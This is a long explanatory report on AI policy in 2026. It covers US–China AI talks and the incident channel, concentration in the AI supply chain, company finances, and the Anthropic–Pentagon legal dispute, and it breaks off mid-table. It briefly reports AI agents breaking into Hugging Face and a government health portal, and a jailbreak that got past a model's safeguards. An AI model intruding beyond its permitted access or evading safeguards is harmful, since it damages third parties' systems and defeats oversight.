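The way the two governments organize their talks makes a bargain of this kind easier to propose. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, which cites Reuters, trade negotiators now do most of the coordination on AI and will probably connect it with export controls. These negotiators meet often and know each other, but a quarrel over tariffs or minerals could also end the AI talks. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade,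 tech disputes linger*.

### The September summit in Washington

American and Chinese officials held one round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Trump administration reopened the subject in May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing. China's foreign ministry said afterwards that the two governments would hold a formal AI dialogue, as the South China Morning Post (2026) reported.

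Economic officials met in New York shortly before Xi's state visit in September and discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warnings, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that Trump said on 24 September that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. At the White House that day, Xi told Trump that the two countries should continue their dialogue, prevent misuse of AI together and keep it under human control, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). If the ministry's account is right, Xi was asking for more than Trump had suggested.

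The White House published its list of results on 25 September, and China published its own the next day. Both governments said they would hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and open a channel for AI incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both leaders had agreed to use that term for the technology. China's list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and does not mention any agreement on terminology. It adds that the two countries' militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

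Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, quickly set a limit on the talks, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

### How the incident channel might work

Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the US government-funded broadcaster VOA that he thinks a likely trigger for using the channel is an AI agent breaking into websites or other systems in either country. OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face, and Australia said one had breached a government health data portal.

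If an American company found that one of its agents had entered a Chinese hospital's network, it would have to tell the US government, whose officials would decide whether the case was serious enough to report. If so, they would contact their Chinese counterparts, who could shut the agent out and would know that the American government regarded the intrusion as an accident. Triolo says both countries would first need rules requiring companies to report serious incidents to their own governments. They would also need a common threshold for notifying each other and probably some technical staff.

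Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks. She thinks both leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

A quick message could stop a government from retaliating against an accident, but the government receiving it would have to decide whether to believe it, because an attacker could describe a deliberate intrusion as an accident. An honest warning might also reveal how a company's systems work or where they are weak, and Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

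The channel doesn't require either country to slow down, which probably made it easier to agree on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. He argues that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

### Trump's "joint guardrails"

Three days before the presidents met again in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). On 19 November, hours before the meeting, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Officials were due to work out the details of the incident channel that day, according to Daily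 Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*.

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the presidents agreed to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship. Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control. Xinhua does not mention guardrails or any progress on the incident channel. The White House had not published its own account when Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* described the meeting.

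The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details or timetable, and that he had just replaced the White House cyber director after a growing number of technology outages. Trump also told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least minimal guardrails. When the interviewer asked what that meant, he said they hadn't gone into definitions, according to a Reuters report carried by HuffPost Greece.

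Bessent was more specific on CNBC, where he said the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, and then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The second version is much weaker, because it could allow a system to choose targets by itself in a small operation or fire defensive missiles without human approval.

The two governments' accounts match on only some of these points:

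| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | Agreed, with the next exchange by November | Agreed, with the next exchange in November |
| Incident channel | Agreed | Agreed |
| Calling AI "super intelligence" | Agreed | Not on the September list |
| Preventing misuse | The dialogue will cover risks | Foreign minister Wang Yi said the leaders agreed to prevent it jointly |
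| Joint guardrails | Trump said he and Xi had agreed to them | Xi called for coordination on safety |
| People in military decisions | Bessent said the presidents had agreed | Xi said AI must stay under human control |

The wording on misuse comes from Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). The presidents may have reached private understandings on the last two subjects, but without a published text, neither government could show that the other had broken them. Their next chance to put an agreement in writing is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

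### Proposals from companies and their staff

Some of the people building AI want to slow down before governments reach any agreement. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to hosting the evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Employees of AI companies have also called for a slower pace in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier".

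Evaluators inside a company could see much of what satellites miss, such as the abilities of an unreleased model or the purpose of a training run. They might therefore become a starting point for international inspections. But China would have little reason to rely on evaluators chosen by American companies, and the United States would want equal access to Chinese laboratories.

Critics object that slowing down would help China. If only American companies paused, their lead would shrink by the length of the pause, so a two-month pause would cut a seven-month lead to five months. Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he says attackers are already using. China's shortage of chips, which Zilan Qian emphasizes, makes a short pause less risky, but China could use a long pause to make more chips.

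A coordinated slowdown could also protect the companies that are already ahead. If the leading developers decided together how fast anyone may advance, they could set a pace that suited them and justify it on safety grounds. Resident evaluators and tighter security would cost a small developer a larger share of its income than a large one. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, so they would probably need the government's permission.

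A rule that slowed only the most capable models would reduce the leaders' advantage, because smaller companies could keep improving while the leaders waited. Whether a slowdown entrenches the leaders therefore depends on whom it covers and who sets the pace. A public body with no stake in any developer would be a safer choice to set the pace than the developers.

### Who would gain power from an agreement

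An agreement between two governments could make the race less dangerous and still leave the important decisions to very few people. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would "never have a problem" while both were in charge, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Trump has about two years left in office. A formal treaty would need two-thirds of the US Senate to support it, so legislators could question it and a later president would find it harder to ignore. A private understanding has neither advantage and lets the two presidents decide what counts as a violation.

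Leading companies could also gain influence, because officials would depend on them for incident reports, technical advice and access to models. The companies might then help write their own limits. Cui Fan, a professor of trade in Beijing, told Global Times that the United States seems to want the two countries to manage risks together while it keeps its technological advantage. That arrangement would benefit American developers.

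Other countries have no announced role in the dialogue or the incident channel, even though AI agents can harm them too. Under the September agreement, Beijing could receive a warning if an American agent broke into a Chinese portal, but the agreement includes no such commitment to Australia. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said in November that the lack of global governance was an "enormous risk" and that international frameworks were overdue. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, according to Stan.

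China has offered other countries more, mainly technology. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations in July, most of them in the Global South. Xi has also proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran (2026). These offers could make the countries that accept them less dependent on American companies and more dependent on Chinese ones, but they don't give those countries a say over what Chinese laboratories build. Not every outside country wants strict common rules. India, for example, favours flexible ones that countries can adapt to local needs.

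The United Nations gives governments a forum to discuss AI but has no power to restrict anyone's development of it. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue among governments. The panel reviews evidence but does not prescribe policy.

A wider AI treaty could still be unequal, as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is. Under that treaty, most countries gave up nuclear weapons and accepted international inspections, while five recognized nuclear powers kept their arsenals and promised to negotiate disarmament. An AI treaty on that pattern would restrict newcomers and leave the United States and China ahead. The countries that supply the chip industry could bargain for better terms, because inspectors would need their help to count advanced chips. Taiwan makes many of those chips, South Korea makes much of the memory, and the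 Netherlands makes the most advanced chipmaking machines.

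## How chips, money and electricity leave a few firms in front

Few companies can build a frontier model, because few can get enough chips, electricity and money at the same time. Chips and electricity reach them through a long chain of suppliers. Buyers can easily switch suppliers at some stages of that chain, but at others only one company can make what they need.

### From chipmaking machines to apps

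Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the smallest circuits onto silicon. Factories in Taiwan, mostly belonging to TSMC, use these machines to produce about 92% of the world's most advanced processors, according to Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. Three companies supply most of the software that engineers use to design chips.

An AI chip also needs memory that can feed it data quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all of this high-bandwidth memory. Advanced packaging then joins the memory and the processor into one unit, and TSMC does about 90% of this work. Nvidia sells about 86% of the finished AI chips. Google and Amazon design their own chips but rely on the same outside factories.

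Most of the chips go into data centres. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have 63% of the market for renting out computing power, and they also rent it to AI developers who compete with them. Each data centre needs a connection to the electricity grid and enough power stations to supply it. In the United States, a new power station typically waits about five years to connect to the grid, up from less than two in 2008. Data centres used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023 and could use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028.

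Electricity is a small part of the total cost of an AI data centre, so a higher price would stop few projects, but the lack of a grid connection can stop any of them. A company that already has connected sites therefore has a head start. Others generate their own power. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) notes that xAI ran temporary turbines in Mississippi and agreed with the state to remove them by July 2027.

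Developers train models in these data centres and sell access to the models, and thousands of other companies build applications on top. Applications are the easiest stage to enter, since a small firm can rent a model and start selling within weeks. The firm may then have to compete with its supplier, because OpenAI and Anthropic sell chatbots and coding tools as well as access to the models behind them. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) warns that developers could use their position in the model market to gain power over applications, where competition would otherwise keep prices down.

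### One scale for every stage

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). They square each company's percentage market share, which gives large shares disproportionate weight, and add up the results. If three companies have 80%, 15% and 5% of a market, the index is 6,400 + 225 + 25 = 6,650. Five companies with 20% each give 5 × 400 = 2,000, and a monopoly gives 10,000.

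Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score, which is 1.5 in the first market and five in the second. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800, and even a market split equally among five companies would exceed that threshold.

Akimitsu, an economist at the State University of New York, applied the index to the whole chain using data available in July 2026. He took the shares from official statistics, industry bodies and market research firms. He squared the share of each supplier listed separately in those sources and left out the small ones grouped together, so his figures are minimums.

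| Stage | Largest suppliers | Index | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium, a metal used in some chips | China, 99% | 9,804 | 1.0 |
| Extreme ultraviolet machines | ASML, 100% | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Chip design software | Top three, 74% | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Top company, about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Cloud computing | Top three, 63% | 1,410 | 7.1 |
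| Use of AI models | Top company, 19% | About 1,150 | 8.7 |

Akimitsu concludes that concentration rises upstream, towards the raw materials, and that public debate has focused on the least concentrated stage. There are exceptions, such as copper mining, which is near the start of the supply chain but scores only 1,206.

He also compares different units, counting companies for chips and models but countries for minerals, so a country with dozens of competing refineries counts as one supplier. When he counts countries for models too, the index for 2026 is about 5,500, higher than the index for memory. That figure is uncertain because it covers only 23 models released by July. In 2025, Chinese developers released 48% of frontier models and American developers 41%, which gives an index of about 4,100.

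The score for models is the least reliable in the table. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers switch easily between models from many companies. Its figures exclude people who use ChatGPT directly and companies with their own contracts with Anthropic. Because OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service designed for switching, the market as a whole is probably more concentrated than its figures show.

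Cen and colleagues used a different method and also found chips and computing to be the most concentrated part of the industry, but they ranked models second. They collected more than 13,000 public documents, used a language model to identify relationships between organizations, and counted each organization's relationships. The best-connected tenth of companies had 86% of the relationships in chips and computing and 85% in models. The method counts a small trial and a billion-dollar contract equally, and the document search started from 36 model developers, which makes those developers look central.

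The paper also concludes that concentration is rising. The top tenth's share has grown since the end of 2023, though that can happen when many small companies with one or two partners join the industry, as they have. But the paper also reports an upward trend in the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same level of concentration, which would normally mean that concentration is falling. So the evidence that the industry is highly concentrated is much better than the evidence that concentration is rising.

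A high score doesn't show how a supplier could use its position. If an input makes up 0.1% of a chip's cost, tripling its price raises the chip's cost by only 0.2%, but losing the input could stop production. For cheap but irreplaceable materials such as gallium, a supplier's power comes from being able to refuse to sell, and governments have refused more often than companies.

### Why size pays

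Developing a frontier model costs billions of dollars before anyone uses it, and serving one more customer costs little by comparison. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to develop and each unit of use costs another $2. A company that sells 10 billion units has an average cost of $3 per unit. A rival that sells one billion has an average cost of $12, so the larger company could profitably charge $5, a price at which its rival would lose money.

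Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one supplier can serve it more cheaply than several could, as with piped water. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* argues that AI has a similar tendency towards monopoly, and that scarce talent, data and computing power strengthen it. The paper predicts that one or a few firms will produce the leading models, and suggests that governments may need to regulate those firms like public utilities.

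The comparison with water pipes is imperfect. A pipe lasts for decades, but a frontier model may lose its lead in months, so the leader has to keep paying for development. Additional use of ordinary software is nearly free, whereas every answer from a model takes computing power, so serving twice as many customers takes roughly twice as many chips. Investors have also been willing so far to pay the development costs of several competing companies.

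The need to pay again for each new model also helps companies that already have customers, because they can use this year's sales to fund next year's model. Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that in the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic took in less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing. By the second quarter of 2026, it took in about $2.08. That left $6 billion that quarter for salaries, research and everything else, while a new competitor would have to raise all its money from investors.

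### What companies earned and spent in 2026

The most detailed figures come from the prospectus Anthropic filed in October before selling shares to the public. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so companies have good reason to be accurate. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier.

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the same six months, which is a poor measure of how its business performed. Most of the loss, $72.4 billion, is an accounting charge. It arose because the company's value rose, which made the notes that investors can convert into shares more valuable. Its operating loss was $693 million, and it made its first operating profit in the second quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

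Anthropic's commitments are much larger than its income. Tully counts $630 billion in contracts for computing capacity and equipment, 70% of which Anthropic can't cancel. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) cites a higher estimate of up to $807 billion, which includes deals that depend on conditions such as how much capacity suppliers deliver. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). At that rate, the contracts Anthropic can't cancel equal more than six years of revenue. The contracts reserve capacity that competitors can't use, but they could ruin the company if its sales stopped growing.

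OpenAI has put off its own share sale until 2027, so the best figures for it are older and less certain. Leaked accounts for 2025 show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, attributes the leak to the journalist Ed Zitron and says the Financial Times verified it.

So far the biggest profits have gone to Nvidia, a chip designer. It had revenue of $115.8 billion and a net profit of $65.3 billion in the three months to 25 October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). That profit was four times Anthropic's revenue for half a year. Nvidia has also promised its suppliers $390 billion, up from $119 billion six months earlier, and the latest increase was mainly for memory. Only three companies make the most advanced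 memory, so a smaller chip designer may struggle to get enough of it.

The owners of the data centres are spending even more. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to invest between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Amazon alone plans to invest $220 billion, compared with the $141 billion that Mowshowitz says Anthropic has raised in total. These totals come from the companies' own forecasts and include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Money doesn't always buy capacity on time. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late.

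Even the richest companies are reaching the limit of what their own income can fund. Those four and Oracle together invested $556.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, while their businesses generated $542.9 billion in cash, according to a Reuters analysis in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). In the most recent quarter, only Microsoft covered its investment with cash from its operations, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). In a November survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big data-centre companies to announce a cut in investment within six months. A cut would weaken the present leaders, but smaller companies that depend on borrowed money would probably suffer first.

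Some of this money also returns to the companies that invested it. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it. Anthropic also buys computing power from SpaceX, which owns Anthropic's rival xAI. Nvidia had $109.7 billion invested in other companies in October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains* (2026). If a chip company invests $10 billion in a developer and the developer spends it on that company's chips, the chip company's revenue rises by $10 billion without any money from the developer's customers. Suppliers' revenue can therefore overstate how much people are paying for AI. Because of these ties, companies that look like independent competitors may also depend on each other.

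### When AI helps to build AI

A developer with the best model can use it to build the next one, and may do so for months before selling it. If that speeds up its research, the developer gains an advantage that competitors can't get with money alone. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's central business plan is to "close the loop" by having AI improve itself, and the company told investors that it will lose to competitors if the plan fails.

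Fortune (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own measurements, Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its software, and the company's engineers deliver about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. Outsiders can't check these figures. The figures also measure the quantity of code rather than how much it improves the models, and AI may write longer programs than a person would.

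Even a true eightfold gain in coding speed would speed up research by much less. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 40 spent writing code and 60 spent running experiments and deciding what to try next. If coding becomes eight times faster, it takes five days and the project takes 65, which is about one and a half times as fast. To go much faster, the company would need AI that chooses better experiments, or more chips to run them on.

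A leader pulls further ahead only if its tools stay better than its competitors', which has not happened reliably so far. In June 2026 Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and xAI, but Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) warned that its lead could be fleeting. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter, partly because users disliked several of its models. By late November it again had the top model on one of the main indexes. That Anthropic lost ground suggests that AI-written code is not enough to secure a lasting lead.

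### From market power to political power

Companies can also use politics to protect their economic power. Akimitsu summarizes the economist Luigi Zingales's 2017 account of how this works. A company with market power earns unusually high profits, which give it the money to influence politicians and a reason to do so. If it succeeds, it gets rules that protect it from competitors and raise its profits, which it can use to buy more influence.

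Nvidia has 86% of the AI chip market and keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after the direct costs of its products. With that market share, its high margin probably reflects both a better product and a lack of competition. Most developers of AI models, by contrast, have only recently made a profit or still lose money. They can pay for political influence with investors' money, before they have much market power to protect.

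AI companies and their investors spend money on politics, but this doesn't always change policy, as the failed ban on state AI laws showed. Nvidia had more success when the Trump administration let it resume some chip sales to China. This is the closest an AI company has come to using its position to win a rule change that brings it more sales. But Nvidia's current forecast assumes no revenue from data-centre chips in China, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026).

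The last step of the loop, in which political favours strengthen a company's market position, is therefore mostly unproven. One reason is that companies in the industry disagree, as Anthropic and Nvidia do over export controls. The loop would be more dangerous if the main companies agreed on a rule that kept out newcomers.

Companies can also shape policy without lobbying. Myers West argues in *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI* that a handful of them have influenced AI research for over a decade, including which careers researchers pursue and which results count as progress. They have also set up their own bodies to write standards where governments failed to act. She gives no measurements, but the mechanism is plausible, because a government with few experts of its own may have to rely on people the industry trained.

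### Open models, falling prices and new leaders

There is also good evidence that AI companies have trouble keeping customers. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a developer that raises its prices too much risks losing customers to them. Akimitsu reports that Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026. OpenRouter's users are unusual, but their behavior shows that people do switch when it is easy.

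Prices for a given level of ability have also fallen quickly. Stanford HAI's 2025 index compared the prices of models that matched GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on a test of general knowledge. In November 2022 such a model cost $20 per million tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. By October 2024 the lowest price was 7 cents, nearly 300 times lower. Better chips and methods would have cut costs even under a monopoly, but a monopolist would have had less reason to pass on the savings.

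The frequent changes of leader are only partial evidence for the same conclusion, because the lead has mostly passed between the same few American companies, which rent from the same cloud providers and buy from the same chip suppliers. People outside that group get lower prices from the competition but no say over what the leaders build.

Open-weight models disperse power more in some uses than in others. A hospital that wants summaries of patients' notes loses little by using an open-weight model from last spring, and it can keep the files on its own computers. It may lose a great deal if it relies on that model to defend its network against attackers who have this autumn's best one, because the outcome then depends mainly on which side has the better system. The same is true of military planning and AI research.

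Users of open-weight models still depend on the rest of the supply chain. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills about a terabyte of memory. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so running one copy takes at least 13 chips unless the model is compressed further. Many organizations would have to rent those chips from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, so they would have a wider choice of models but still rely on the same data centres.

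The supply of new open-weight models also depends on a few developers. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, and a company that gives away its parameters has to fund the training some other way. Z.ai has already delayed releases for lack of chips, and any of these developers could keep its next model private. Users of open-weight models would then fall further behind each time the leading companies released a new model.

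## How governments and AI companies contend for control

Companies that build frontier AI depend on governments for permits, export licences and contracts, and governments depend on these companies for systems they would struggle to build themselves. Each can hurt the other, though usually with some harm to itself.

### What each side can do to the other

Governments have the more formal powers, most of which are much older than the AI industry.

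| Government power | Example | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million | The company may not need the money |
| Licences | Export controls on chips and models | They cost the country's own industry sales |
| Investigations | Antitrust and consumer-protection inquiries | They can take years |
| Emergency powers | The Defense Production Act | Courts have hardly tested it on AI |
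| Ownership | The US government's stake of about 10% in Intel, agreed in 2025 | The government shares any losses |

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other work. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report their largest training runs.

Companies have less formal kinds of power. They employ most of the people who understand the systems, so officials often have to ask them what a model can do, and they own the data centres that many agencies use. They can also refuse to sell, as Google did in 2018 when it decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven after thousands of its employees protested. But other companies took over the work, and the armed forces still use Maven. Elon Musk had more leverage in September 2022, because Ukraine had no comparable alternative to Starlink, his satellite internet service. He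 declined Ukraine's request to switch it on near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet.

A race between nations gives both governments and AI companies more to bargain with. A company can argue that restricting it would help China, and an official who half believes this will hesitate to delay its next model. But if AI will decide the next war, a company that refuses to supply it to the government looks like a danger to the country, and officials have a reason to command the company to do so. Anthropic argues that the United States must stay ahead of China in AI. A defense secretary could agree and conclude that no private company should limit how the armed forces use AI.

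### What Anthropic and the Pentagon wanted

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. By the following summer Anthropic had a Top Secret clearance and a $200 million agreement, according to the undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms already allowed the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis.

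That autumn the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but still refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines select and kill people without a human decision.

In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill the wrong people. He also argued that AI enables surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and he offered to help the department move to another supplier.

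The department objected to a supplier having any say over lawful operations. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends this position for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticize the government or turn down its business, but thinks the armed forces can't make reliable plans if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

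The department has a democratic argument, since Americans elected the president and not Amodei. But Congress has passed few laws about military AI, so "lawful" often means whatever the executive's lawyers approve, sometimes in secret. Removing the company's limits would leave many of these decisions to the executive alone, at least until Congress or the courts stepped in.

### The government's response

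Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on American systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential.

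Anthropic refused, and on the afternoon of the deadline Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even non-military business. Yet his department also required Anthropic to keep providing Claude for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. American planners had used Claude to help select targets in Iran that same month.

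The contract gave the government little leverage because it was worth at most $50 million every six months, about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The ban on contractors was much more threatening because companies such as Amazon and Google sell Anthropic computing power and also work for the Pentagon. Anthropic told the courts it could lose hundreds of millions or billions of dollars in cancelled contracts.

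### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had applied the label under two different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had not given the company a chance to respond beforehand.

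Lin relied heavily on how officials had behaved. Their whole justification was a four-page memo they wrote after taking two of the three measures she was reviewing. Right after announcing the ban, the department kept negotiating with Anthropic and told it that "we are very close here". By August the government was discussing using Mythos, Anthropic's newer model, for sensitive work. Lin thought nobody who really feared sabotage would act this way. She left the department free to choose another supplier.

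The ruling did not remove the designation under the second law. Michael said afterwards that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*. In April, a federal appeals court in Washington had already declined to suspend that designation, weighing financial harm to one company against interference with the military during a war. On 25 September, the appeals court upheld it by two votes to one.

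The majority held that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and permitted by contract, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but thought the second law made motives irrelevant. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

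The courts also emphasized different facts about Claude. Once Anthropic has delivered the version for national security customers, it can't see how the department uses the model or enforce its usage policy by technical means. That helped persuade Lin that the company could not sabotage an operation. The appeals judges gave more weight to the training Anthropic does before delivery, because training can make a model refuse certain requests and so lets a developer limit what its customers can do.

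Every large developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If a future government can treat such training as a supply chain risk, it could threaten any AI supplier in the same way. Anthropic similarly argues in its rehearing request that the ruling could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. If Anthropic wins, a developer could keep its limits and lose only the contract, as usually happens when a buyer and a seller disagree.

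Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small sample. In the meantime, the Pentagon can remove Claude and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but other federal agencies can still buy it.

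The dispute shows that one company's refusal achieves little when there are other suppliers. Anthropic kept its two limits, but the Pentagon can ask another developer to do the same work. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic. A limit shared by all the leading developers would be harder to avoid, but the public would then have reason to ask who gave those companies the right to set it.

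### The order that switched off a model

Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because of a government order. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, days after the model's release, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. The letter barred all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using Fable 5 or the more powerful Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic shut both models off for everyone.

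The letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. It said the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, no leading developer could release a new model. This is the company's own assessment, and officials may have known of dangers they did not disclose.

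Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, calls the order the first known American use of export control powers of this kind. Anthropic was suing the government over the Pentagon's ban at the time, but in its statement it called the order a misunderstanding and did not allege retaliation. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a fragile truce.

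Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed the order that left reviews of new models voluntary. The government had chosen not to impose a general testing rule, yet it could still, within hours, take a product away from what Anthropic says were hundreds of millions of users. Light regulation left the companies still exposed to government intervention, without published standards to meet or a clear procedure for appealing.

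Anthropic says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe models under a law with a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. An official facing an urgent danger might object that this process would take too long. The law could let officials suspend a model briefly in an emergency, provided they soon had to justify the suspension to a judge.

### Who signed the White House Accord

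On 29 September, four days after the appeals court ruled against Anthropic, Amodei joined Trump at the White House to sign the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and AMD, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and two Palantir executives attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

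The one-page accord asks for four layers of control:

| Layer | What it should do | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
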